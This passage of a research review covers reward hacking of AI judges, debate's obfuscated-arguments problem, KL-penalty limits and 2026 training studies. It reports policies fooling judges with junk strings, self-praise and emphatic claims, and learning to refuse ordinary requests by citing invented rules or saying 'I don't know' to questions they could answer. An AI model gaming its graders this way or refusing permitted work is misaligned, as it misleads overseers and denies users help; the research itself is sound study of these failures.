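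This is weaker evidence for the old defenses than it first appears. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking. Their definition counts any reversal, however small, even one that training would never encounter. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from work by Laidlaw and others, which considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward for the starting policy. Under this definition, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the starting policy. A gold reward that peaks at 1.25 and slips to 1.16 is therefore not a failure, since the starting policy scored zero. Better oversight might meet this standard, though it can't realistically meet the stricter one.

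### Flaws that neither side can find

The case for debate depends on the critic getting better at exposing errors as fast as the policy gets better at making them. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that this can fail when they had people debate physics problems before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither knew where the mistake was. They call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

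A dishonest debater can build such an argument without knowing where its flaws are. The debater picks a relevant claim that has about an even chance of being true, argues that it supports the wrong answer, and repeats this with further claims. Before long, the argument probably contains several false claims, which together can support almost any conclusion. The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere.

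Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes, as an example of the problem. A quick test shows that the number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater who denies that it has any can split the claim in two: no factor lies below some number X, and none lies above it. The honest debater knows that one part is false. But anyone who could reliably say which part was false could factor the number, and there is no known practical way to do that.

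The judge could distrust long arguments in which nobody can point to a flaw, but some correct arguments are also long and depend on every step. A dishonest critic can claim that such an argument has a hidden flaw. Whether or not the flaw exists, the judge sees a complicated argument in which nearly every step checked turns out to be right. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust only arguments in which random checking would probably find a flaw if there were one, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. If the debaters have limited computing power, the problems that debate can settle shrink from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems for which a fast randomized procedure can check a written proof. Barnes and Christiano suspect that amplification has the same limit.

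A debater can hide a flaw in an argument with far less effort than its opponent needs to find it, so making both debaters more capable may not help the honest one. If these obfuscated arguments win, training will also make them more common, which bears directly on overoptimization.

### Debating with probabilities

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offers one solution, a form of debate in which the side arguing for the correct answer can win with limited computation. However, the debaters must write out a complete argument that a person could check, which gives up the main advantage of a short debate. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to keep that advantage by changing the critic's role.

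In their game, a *prover* answers the question and breaks the argument into smaller claims. The critic, now called the *estimator*, only states how likely each claim is to be true and no longer has to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on that claim until what remains is small enough for a person to check. The prover's reward grows with the estimator's error, but only if the prover named its direction correctly.

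Suppose an argument has 100 parts, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 99% chance of being true. Whichever part the prover picks is almost certainly true, so the estimate is off by only one percentage point. If the prover hides a flaw among 100 smaller claims in the next round, the estimate is off by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding flaws it can't locate.

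The estimator can also defeat some correct arguments by casting a little doubt on many parts at once. To guarantee that a correct answer can win, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be *stable*, meaning that if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. A small ρ means a robust argument. Their example is the claim that most studies support a drug when two-thirds do. Overturning the majority requires a quarter of the supporting studies to be wrong, so ρ is 4. For a chain of 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100.

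The July 2026 version of the paper, which corrects an error in the earlier main theorem, proves two guarantees. A prover who has a correct, stable argument and can answer every question it raises can earn an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. If the prover's answers are wrong, an estimator with somewhat more computing power can hold the average payoff below any small margin η. The second guarantee does not require stability, so when no stable argument exists, the game rejects correct answers along with wrong ones.

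Developers could then tell from the prover's average payoff whether training had worked, without an answer key. This would help greatly with early stopping, which an ordinary proxy score can't guide. But the signal may be very faint. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the guaranteed payoff is 1/4,096, while the payoff from the last round alone can be as high as 1. The margin η must be even smaller than the guaranteed payoff, and the theorem's bound on the estimator's computation grows with 1/η² and exponentially with the number of parts at each level.

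The theorem also assumes that the person's final check is correct and that training finds the game's equilibrium. Training may not find it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models in a version of the game and did not get truthful reasoning.

### What a KL penalty can guarantee

If some errors get past every overseer, developers still need to limit the damage. The size of the KL penalty for making an answer more common doesn't depend on how badly the judge overrates that answer. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this can make the penalty useless. They treat the score as true quality plus an error, and ask how common very large errors are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

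Suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces them once in a thousand answers raises its average score by at least about a point, with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. Producing scores above a million once in a million answers gives at least the same gain with about 0.00003 nats. With still rarer and more extreme scores, a policy can reach any average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If these scores are due to errors, the answers are hardly better than before. With a light tail such as e^(−t), each of these two policies would require about 1 nat.

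Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they tested, the larger of which had 7 billion parameters. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored about 1.9 points above the average, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These models are small by current standards, but many AI judges avoid the problem entirely because their scores are bounded. Many only accept or reject an answer, or grade it from 0 to 9, which limits the size of any error.

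Optimization can be unsafe even when errors are bounded or light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors have sufficiently light tails and are independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. Independence is the harder condition to meet. For example, a judge could score very good and very bad answers perfectly but make large errors in both directions on mediocre ones. This judge is right on average at every level of quality, but its highest scores go mostly to mediocre answers that it overrates, so hard optimization produces mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall even though reward models seem to have light tails.

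If the gold reward is a share between 0 and 1, such as accuracy, a KL limit bounds how much it can change, whatever errors the judge makes. By Pinsker's inequality, the change is at most √(KL/2), so a policy held to 0.02 nats can lose at most ten percentage points of accuracy. At 2 nats the bound is 100 points, which guarantees nothing, and best-of-n sampling reaches 2 nats with only about 20 samples. At the distances that useful training covers, a KL penalty therefore works only if the judge's errors happen to be mild.

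### If one answer in 1,000 fools the judge

A hypothetical example shows how much a better but imperfect overseer could help. Suppose one answer in 1,000 fools the judge into giving it a top score that no sound answer reaches. Best-of-n picks such an answer whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^n, or 1% at n = 10 and 63% at n = 1,000.

If a critic exposes nine in ten of these answers, only one answer in 10,000 still fools the judge. The risk at n = 1,000 drops from 63% to about 10%, but it climbs back to 63% at n = 10,000. The KL at which the risk reaches 63% rises from 5.9 nats to 8.2, so the critic allows about 2.3 nats more optimization at the same risk. A critic that exposed 99 in 100 would allow 4.6 nats more, because each tenfold cut in the share of answers that fool the judge adds the same 2.3 nats.

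The example assumes that the samples are independent, that the critic catches the same share of bad answers at every n, and that an answer that fools the judge is always chosen. The last assumption fails if the judge only accepts or rejects, because sound answers can then tie for the top score. If half of all answers are sound and accepted, and ties are broken at random, the chosen answer is bad only 0.2% of the time without the critic, however large n is. On a hard question where only one answer in 10,000 is sound, the chosen answer is bad 91% of the time without the critic and 50% with it. This kind of overoptimization is therefore most dangerous on questions that the policy rarely gets right.

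Reinforcement learning can exploit the judge with less KL divergence from the initial policy than best-of-n, because the policy can learn which answers the judge wrongly rewards and repeat them. Giving such answers 10% of the time requires a KL of only 0.37 nats without the critic and 0.6 nats with it. Giving them every time requires 6.9 nats without the critic and 9.2 nats with it.

Supporters of debate would reject the assumption that the critic's success rate stays fixed, since the critic trains along with the policy. For best-of-n, the share of answers that fool the judge would have to fall by a factor of about 2.7 for every additional nat of optimization to keep the risk constant. A critic that learned quickly enough could achieve this, and the gold reward might then never decline. Obfuscated arguments are the main theoretical reason to doubt that a critic can keep up for long.

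### How much is at stake

Researchers who expect policies to exploit a judge's errors still disagree about how much harm this would do. The broader aim of debate research is a reward that a model can't hack, according to an informal description by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that Stein-Perlman relayed in an online discussion. The hope is that such a reward would make misaligned models less likely, including models that scheme, or secretly pursue their own goals.

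One participant replied that the best reason to want accurate rewards is that a model trained on a flawed reward is less useful. This participant thought that flawed rewards would make serious misalignment more likely, but not overwhelmingly so. They also thought that exploitation of a flawed reward was unlikely to cause a catastrophe without warning, because earlier models would already have caused smaller, visible problems in the same way. Another participant was unsure how flawed rewards affect scheming and thought that the effect could be large.

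Christiano and colleagues warned in 2018 that a system rewarded for user satisfaction might keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings, and that such behavior at scale could lead to "systemic crashes". *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes how lost usefulness could itself be dangerous. An AI that mostly wants to help, but also wants to score well, might do safety research too carelessly to reduce the risks from later systems.

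The disagreement affects how strict the defenses should be. If overoptimization mainly makes the model less useful, developers should optimize until the gold reward peaks, and going slightly past the peak does little harm. If reward hacking leads to wider misalignment, stopping at the peak may be too late, because a policy can learn to exploit its judge in some cases while its answers are still improving on average.

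## Training runs against a single AI judge

In the simplest form of AI feedback, one language model grades the policy's answers without a critic, answer key or human. In 2026, several groups tested whether such a judge can train a policy for a long time without loss of quality. Most used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

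### A gold score that kept rising

Liu and colleagues adapted the 2022 design of Gao and colleagues to AI judges. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It graded about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the team used the grades to train smaller judges, starting from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others, the reasoning judges, wrote out an analysis first. The team trained the reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters, in two steps, first to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then by reinforcement learning with a reward for matching its scores.

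Three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters then trained for up to 1,200 steps, with one of these judges as the only source of reward. During training, both the training judge and the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while the gold score rose and then fell. With a larger judge, the gold score peaked higher and fell later, but it still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge, and a KL penalty did not prevent the fall either.

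With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule against them and add a note approving the refusal. The usual test for overoptimization, a fall in the gold score, would not have detected this. The gold judge's instructions already said to give very low marks to answers written to trick a judge. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, but the gold judge still didn't detect it.

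The trick also won high scores from a judge that wasn't used in training. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy with 8 billion parameters scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts, where a second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 86.2%. The other two policies trained with score-giving reasoning judges did worse on the benchmark.

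An AI gold judge can therefore reveal overoptimization but cannot rule it out. A rising gold score may mean that the answers are improving, or that the policy has found an error that the training judge and the gold judge share. The second is likely here, because the reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning. When the team trained reasoning judges without that step, the gold score rose and then fell, as before. Imitating the gold judge more closely narrowed the reward-label gap, but the policy then exploited differences between the gold judge's verdicts and what people want.

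Testing the judges on a fixed set of answers also would not have shown a developer which ones would hold up in training. The team measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 examples, using a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
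| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's written criteria | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, not trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Policies trained against the judge with the highest agreement hacked it, while the gold score kept rising for policies trained against the judge with the lowest agreement. The test answers came from ordinary language models that had never trained against any of these judges, so the test could not measure how a judge would handle the answers that training produces.

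### Checking the judge against an answer key

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics problems. The problems had known answers, so solutions could be checked against an answer key, which a policy can't fool the way it can fool an AI judge. The judges, which had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The reward was the judge's estimated probability that the solution was right. Wang ran twelve pairings of judge and policy for 150 to 250 steps, with no KL penalty.

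The judges accepted more answers as training went on, but the policies did not get better at mathematics. The best average improvement in any pairing was 3.7 percentage points on 200 held-out problems, about the size of the sampling error. Results depended heavily on the judge. With the smaller policy and a 1-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose from 62% to 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% and accuracy fell to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, accuracy ended at its starting level.

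Wang then repeated the training, using the answer key instead of a judge to determine rewards. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges were the reason it had not improved before. The smaller policy made no detectable gain even with correct rewards, so its earlier failure to improve is weak evidence against the judges, but its steep decline under the weakest judges is stronger evidence against those judges.

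Wang points out that these results lack the early improvement of the 2022 curves. The judges accepted many wrong answers from the start, and training made those answers more common. The 7-billion-parameter judge's false-positive rate on the smaller policy's answers also rose, from 16% to 47%. A typical answer that fooled it was fluent and correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that a judge shown a finished answer measures its plausibility rather than its correctness.

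Kenton and colleagues had suggested that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang tested whether the judge's relative strength determines how soon the policy fools it by comparing a judge six times the size of its policy with one about five times the size of its policy. If it did, fooling the first judge should have taken at least as long, but its policy did so 3.5 times sooner. The judge's ability to tell the policy's right answers from its wrong ones before training seemed to matter instead. Judges that were better at this were fooled less badly, though twelve pairings are too few to rule out an effect of relative strength. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment provides little evidence about overseeing models far more capable than the judge.

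### Judges that follow a checklist

Many open-ended tasks have no answer key, so developers often give the judge a rubric for each prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of points earned. Breaking one large judgment into many small ones should make errors less likely.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested this on medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on rewards from either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but its scores were not used as rewards. The strong judge agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, and the weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. All runs used a mild KL penalty.

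Every 25 steps, the team measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members said the policy had not met. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. In medicine, policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge at about the same rate as the smaller policy.

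The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied the required point without stating it, or covered the right topic too imprecisely. Each kind made up roughly a third of the errors, and the proportions barely changed during training.

HealthBench, a medical benchmark written by physicians, served as an outside check. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. (The paper reports that the policy lost a quarter of its gain, but the loss calculated from these scores is about a fifth.) With the strong judge, the score rose to 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at the end. On this measure, only the run with the weak judge needed a stopping rule.

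A different measure leads to the opposite conclusion about the strong judge. The team asked the three panel models to compare the medical policy's answers before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the answers gained 1.07 points for completeness after training but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall. They also became nearly three times as long.

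The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or other faults. A policy can therefore get a higher score by adding material, even if some of it is wrong. This is a label-intent gap, and even a judge that applied these rubrics perfectly would have rewarded the longer answers. HealthBench also gives 76% of its weight to things an answer should include, which may be why it missed most of the damage. The evidence is limited because the team did only one training run per combination, and the comparisons without a rubric also came from AI models.

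The study also offers a way to decide when to stop training without a panel. The researchers show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training reward couldn't be used to find that peak, because it was highest at or near the end of every run. However, the difference measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't be used to detect flaws in the rubric itself. In the strong judge's medical run, the difference kept shrinking to the end, while the panel's opinion of the answers without the rubric got worse.

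In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted the judge's error themselves, so they did not have to find a trustworthy gold measure. One 27-billion-parameter judge graded answers against a rubric. A second copy checked for one feature unrelated to the task (particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or an unusual format) and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever it appeared. The proxy reward was the grade plus the bonus, and the grade alone measured whether the answers were improving.

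The team trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each of the four errors on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for medical questions. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the first judge's grade stalled or fell while the proxy reward rose. The exploitation started between steps 68 and 478. In the other two runs, the policy never found the bonus, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature by chance.

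Hacking began earliest when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. Self-praise was initially more common in poor answers, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it on either dataset. Once exploited, however, self-praise did more damage than the other rewarded features. Training without a planted error raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Scores on Arena-Hard, which relies on an AI judge, did not always reflect the damage. After training on instructions, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, higher than the 8.5 scored by the policy trained without a planted error.

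These runs also show that a developer could use the training logs to find where hacking began, even without watching the right measure. The team built an AI agent that read samples of the policy's answers and scores, without access to the separate grades. It placed the start of hacking within 16 steps of the reference point in five of the six runs and 82 steps late in the sixth.

### Which errors a policy finds

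A judge may have many flaws that a policy never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that compare a mathematical answer with the correct one. Some of these judges accept junk, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. Training can only reinforce such an answer if the policy happens to produce it and the judge then accepts it. The researchers call the expected number of times this happens per step the *exposure*:

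exposure = answers per step × how often the policy gives the junk answer × the judge's false-positive rate for it.

With 256 answers per step, a junk answer that the policy gives 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 6, meaning the judge accepts it about 6 times per step on average. If the policy gives it only 0.3% of the time, the exposure is about 0.5.

The team used a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, seven judges and 14 types of junk answer. On its own, the policy produced junk in only 19 of about 175,000 answers, so the researchers mixed junk answers into its earlier fine-tuning data in different amounts. They then ran 36 main training runs of 300 steps each, without a KL penalty.

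In all 12 runs where the policy came to exploit a junk answer, the first one it exploited had the highest exposure. The junk answer with the highest false-positive rate was exploited first in only six of those runs. The policy never came to exploit a junk answer with an exposure below 1.92. In six further runs, the team planted only two types of junk answer and recorded in advance which one it expected the policy to exploit. Its predictions were correct every time.

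A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to its safety. One judge graded 97.9% of the policy's ordinary answers correctly, and the model it was built from graded 93.3% correctly. The policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems, but the less accurate judge in only one run. This happened because the more accurate judge accepted the lone bracket on 63% of problems, while the other accepted it on 13%.

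All of the exploitation happened on hard problems, and the arithmetic of GRPO explains why. With eight answers to a prompt, of which the judge accepts a share q, the boost to each accepted answer is

√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

On easy problems, the judges accepted about 64% of answers, so a junk answer they accepted earned a boost of about 0.7. On hard problems, they accepted about 20%, and the boost was about 1.9. Accepted junk answers therefore get the largest boost on problems the policy rarely solves honestly.

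These results suggest that developers can judge when a defense is needed by sampling the policy before training, testing the judge on known tricks and calculating the exposure of each. In the main runs, the judge rewarded a trick between 234 and 804 times before its use rose sharply, so higher exposure means that exploitation starts earlier. At the policy's natural rate of junk answers, exposure would be below 0.03 even if the judge accepted them all. If the same relation held at that rate, exploitation would take many thousands of steps, and a clean run of 300 steps would be little evidence that a much longer run would stay clean.

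The same reasoning helps explain why Wang's policies needed no planted tricks. A policy that is weak at mathematics often gives plausible wrong answers. The smaller policy gave about 50 wrong answers among the 64 it sampled at each step. At the start, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted 45% of these, or about 22 per step, and a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 16%, or about 8 per step. The policy reached Wang's lower threshold for having fooled the judge after about 14 steps with the smaller judge and 49 with the larger one. At the starting rates, each judge would by then have accepted 300 to 400 wrong answers. This is within the range that Lyu and colleagues found, though the two studies define the start of hacking differently.

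Fixing a known flaw may not help for long. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first junk answer to appear in a run, the policy started exploiting another one only 10 to 20 steps later. The audit also covers only tricks that someone has already thought of, so it would not have covered the invented rules in the runs of Liu and colleagues.

### Correct answers that the judge rejects

A judge can also do harm by rejecting good answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) examined how a judge's mistakes on training questions affect a policy's behavior on new ones. In 814 runs, they trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Each run lasted 120 steps, with 750 training questions and a KL penalty.

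Policies learned to exploit a judge's mistakes about individual answers, but this barely carried over to new questions. One experiment used a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern for the policy to learn. After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, so the policy had learned which wrong answers it accepted. On new questions the grader accepted 35–36%, the rate expected by chance. Results with real judges were nearly the same. They favored the wrong answers of the policies trained against them by 34 percentage points on training questions and by 3 on new ones.

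A judge's mistake about a whole kind of question spread to other questions of that kind. A lenient judge never teaches a policy to admit ignorance, so the researchers made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, one judge accepted an answer only if it rated the probability of being correct above 0.98. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it rated that answer at 0.96. The training questions included twelve former states whose capitals the Llama model knew, and this judge rejected the model's correct answers for eleven of them. After training, the model said "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known, but it still answered questions about present-day countries. It had not lost the knowledge. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

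To show that those few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance held the other verdicts fixed and changed only the twelve. With a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key would, the model refused 5% of new questions about former-state capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when it rejected them all. With a stricter grader, rejecting four of the twelve was enough to make the model refuse 85%.

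Training on the majority vote of five judges did not help, even though the vote distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the individual judges did. At the strict setting, the vote still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve, and the two models refused to answer for 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they knew. The judges came from different developers but had low confidence in the same answers, much as the reward models studied by Eisenstein and colleagues made the same errors as one another.

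This loss occurs because the judge underrates ordinary correct answers from the first step and the policy generalizes from those verdicts, so the damage doesn't depend on a long search for a loophole. The rise and fall of the 2022 curves comes instead from answers that the proxy overrates. The loss can also occur while the average gold reward is rising. When two of the judges were set to accept as many answers as the answer key, the Llama model's score on new questions rose from 80.7 to between 81 and 82, yet it refused to give about 40% of the former-state capitals it had known. Stopping training at the peak of the average would not have avoided the fault, and the KL penalty did not prevent it.

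One remedy was to do without the judge. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model, treated the most common one as correct if at least 20 samples agreed, and otherwise rewarded only "I don't know". Policies trained this way scored on average within 0.2 points of those trained with the answer key, and refused about a tenth of the questions about capitals of former states. The method suits questions with short answers that can be counted, and setting the threshold requires some labeled examples. The finding that losses spread is also limited to such questions. In one attempt on a different task, deciding which requests to refuse, the judges' errors did not cluster by kind, so the experiment could not show whether losses spread there too.

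Yue and Vance recommend that developers who do use a judge test it before training by running it on questions that the model answers consistently and counting its rejections by question type. The policy will probably stop answering any type that the judge mostly rejects.

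## KL penalties, ensembles and other defenses tested on AI judges

Most of the runs against a single AI judge left out the standard defenses or kept one at a fixed, mild setting. A few experiments varied the defense while keeping the judge and task the same, so they can show how much the defense contributes. Their results conflict most on the KL penalty.

### A KL penalty that failed and one that helped

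Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against their largest non-reasoning judge, which had 14 billion parameters. They trained it without a KL penalty and with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policy hacked the judge in every run, and the penalty made little difference to the gold score. Gao and colleagues reported a similar result for reward models in 2022.

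Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a KL penalty can help. They trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school mathematics problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter judge scored each solution for correctness from 1 to 5. Without a defense, the policies learned to confuse the judge with strings of brackets and invented HTML tags. They compared this undefended training with training under a KL penalty of weight 0.05 and under their own method, gradient regularization. They also repeated the training with an answer key in place of the judge. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

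| Defense | 0.5B policy, AI judge | 1.5B policy, AI judge | 0.5B policy, answer key | 1.5B policy, answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

The KL penalty prevented the larger policy from collapsing but barely helped the smaller one, whose gain of 3.5 points is about the size of the variation between its three runs. The evidence for the penalty therefore comes mainly from a single run of the larger policy. Even in that run, the judge's errors lowered accuracy by about 17 points compared with using the answer key. The penalty can also do harm when the reward is accurate, as it lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by 8 points when the answer key provided the reward.

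A likely explanation for the two groups' disagreement is that their tasks differed. The size of the judge can't explain it, because the penalty failed with the larger judge, and neither can the nominal strength of the penalty, because both groups tried a weight of 0.05. The judge in the mathematics runs saw the correct answer next to the policy's, so it only had to compare them, and a policy that solved the problem could expect a high score. The remaining tricks were strange pieces of text, which incur a large KL penalty. Suppose a trick needs 20 stray symbols, each of which the starting model would write one time in a thousand. Using the trick routinely adds about 6.9 nats per symbol to the KL divergence, or 138 in all. At a weight of 0.05, that is a penalty of 6.9 points, while the correctness score was worth at most 2. The judge in the runs of Liu and colleagues graded open-ended answers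 without a reference, and it may have overrated answers much closer to what the policy already wrote.

The same KL penalty weight can also have different effects in different algorithms. Liu and colleagues used ordinary GRPO, which takes the difference between each answer's score and its group's average, then divides it by the spread of the group's scores. Once scores cluster near the top of the scale, a difference of a tenth of a point can count as much as a two-point difference did earlier. The penalty therefore gets relatively weaker as the policy learns to get high scores from the judge. Ackermann and colleagues used a version without this division, so a given KL always carried the same penalty in points.

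Training time may matter too. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps, which took about 120 hours on dozens of GPUs. Ackermann and colleagues report an 84-minute run on eight GPUs, though with much smaller models. If a penalty mainly slows the policy down, as it did in 2022, a longer run could still have ended in hacking. Neither group varied these factors one at a time, so the explanation is still uncertain.

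### Penalizing steep rewards

Gradient regularization is based on the idea that a policy often hacks a judge by finding a narrow peak in its scores. Two nearly identical answers should be similar in true quality, so if the judge scores them very differently, at least one score must be wrong.

Ackermann and colleagues turn this into a bound. Suppose the true rewards of two answers within distance δ of each other can differ by at most Lδ. Let P be the probability that two answers sampled from the policy are this close and yet differ in proxy reward by more than K, where K is larger than Lδ. The proxy's excess error, measured by the Bradley-Terry loss, is then at least

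2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² P.

With K = 2 and Lδ = 0.5, this comes to about 0.13P. A policy that avoids such pairs removes this source of error, although the proxy hasn't changed.

Developers can't measure P during training, but they can measure how steeply the average reward rises as the policy's weights change. The slope is steep on the way up a narrow peak and gentler on the way up a broad one. Gradient regularization therefore subtracts a charge proportional to the square of the slope from the reward. In practice, each training step computes the usual gradient g₁, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, and computes a second gradient g₂ from the same answers. The update is

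g₁ + (γ/ε)(g₂ − g₁),

where ε sets the size of the shift and γ the strength of the charge. In the mathematics runs both were 0.001, so the formula reduces to g₂. The policy simply followed the slope measured at slightly worse weights. This costs little. On a harder set of mathematics problems, an update took 0.15 seconds instead of 0.06, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

On GSM8K, the method beat the KL penalty with both policies and both kinds of reward. With the method, the smaller policy also learned about as much from the 1.5-billion-parameter judge as it did from a 4-billion-parameter judge with no defense. The method's lead over the KL penalty is less certain than it looks in the table, because the researchers reused the strengths of both defenses from earlier experiments instead of tuning them for this task.

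In the run that the researchers plot, the slope rose as hacking began, so a developer might also use it to decide when to stop without knowing the true answers.

The same mechanism may explain why it helps to update the reference policy from which a KL penalty measures distance. In tests with a reward model instead of an AI judge, Ackermann and colleagues replaced the reference policy with the current policy every 200 steps. A 1-billion-parameter policy's summaries then beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% when the reference policy was fixed. In theory, k rounds of this lead to the same policy as a single run with the penalty divided by k, but in the experiments no fixed penalty matched the result. Late in each round, the slope fell and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers.

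Gradient regularization does not protect against errors the judge makes over a broad area, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. Such areas are common in mathematics. A solution with a slip in its last step reads almost the same as a correct one, and a judge without the answer may accept both. The two solutions then get the same score, so the slope does not reveal the error. The judge in these experiments saw the correct answer, so the method has not been tested on the fluent wrong solutions that fooled Wang's judges.

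### Four evaluators that failed together

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K by having it grade its own solutions. After each solution, they asked the current version of the policy whether the answer was correct and used the log probability of "yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the accuracy from training with an answer key.

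When training went on much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic. Some contained emphatic claims that the answer was the only logical conclusion, and others repeated the final answer over and over.

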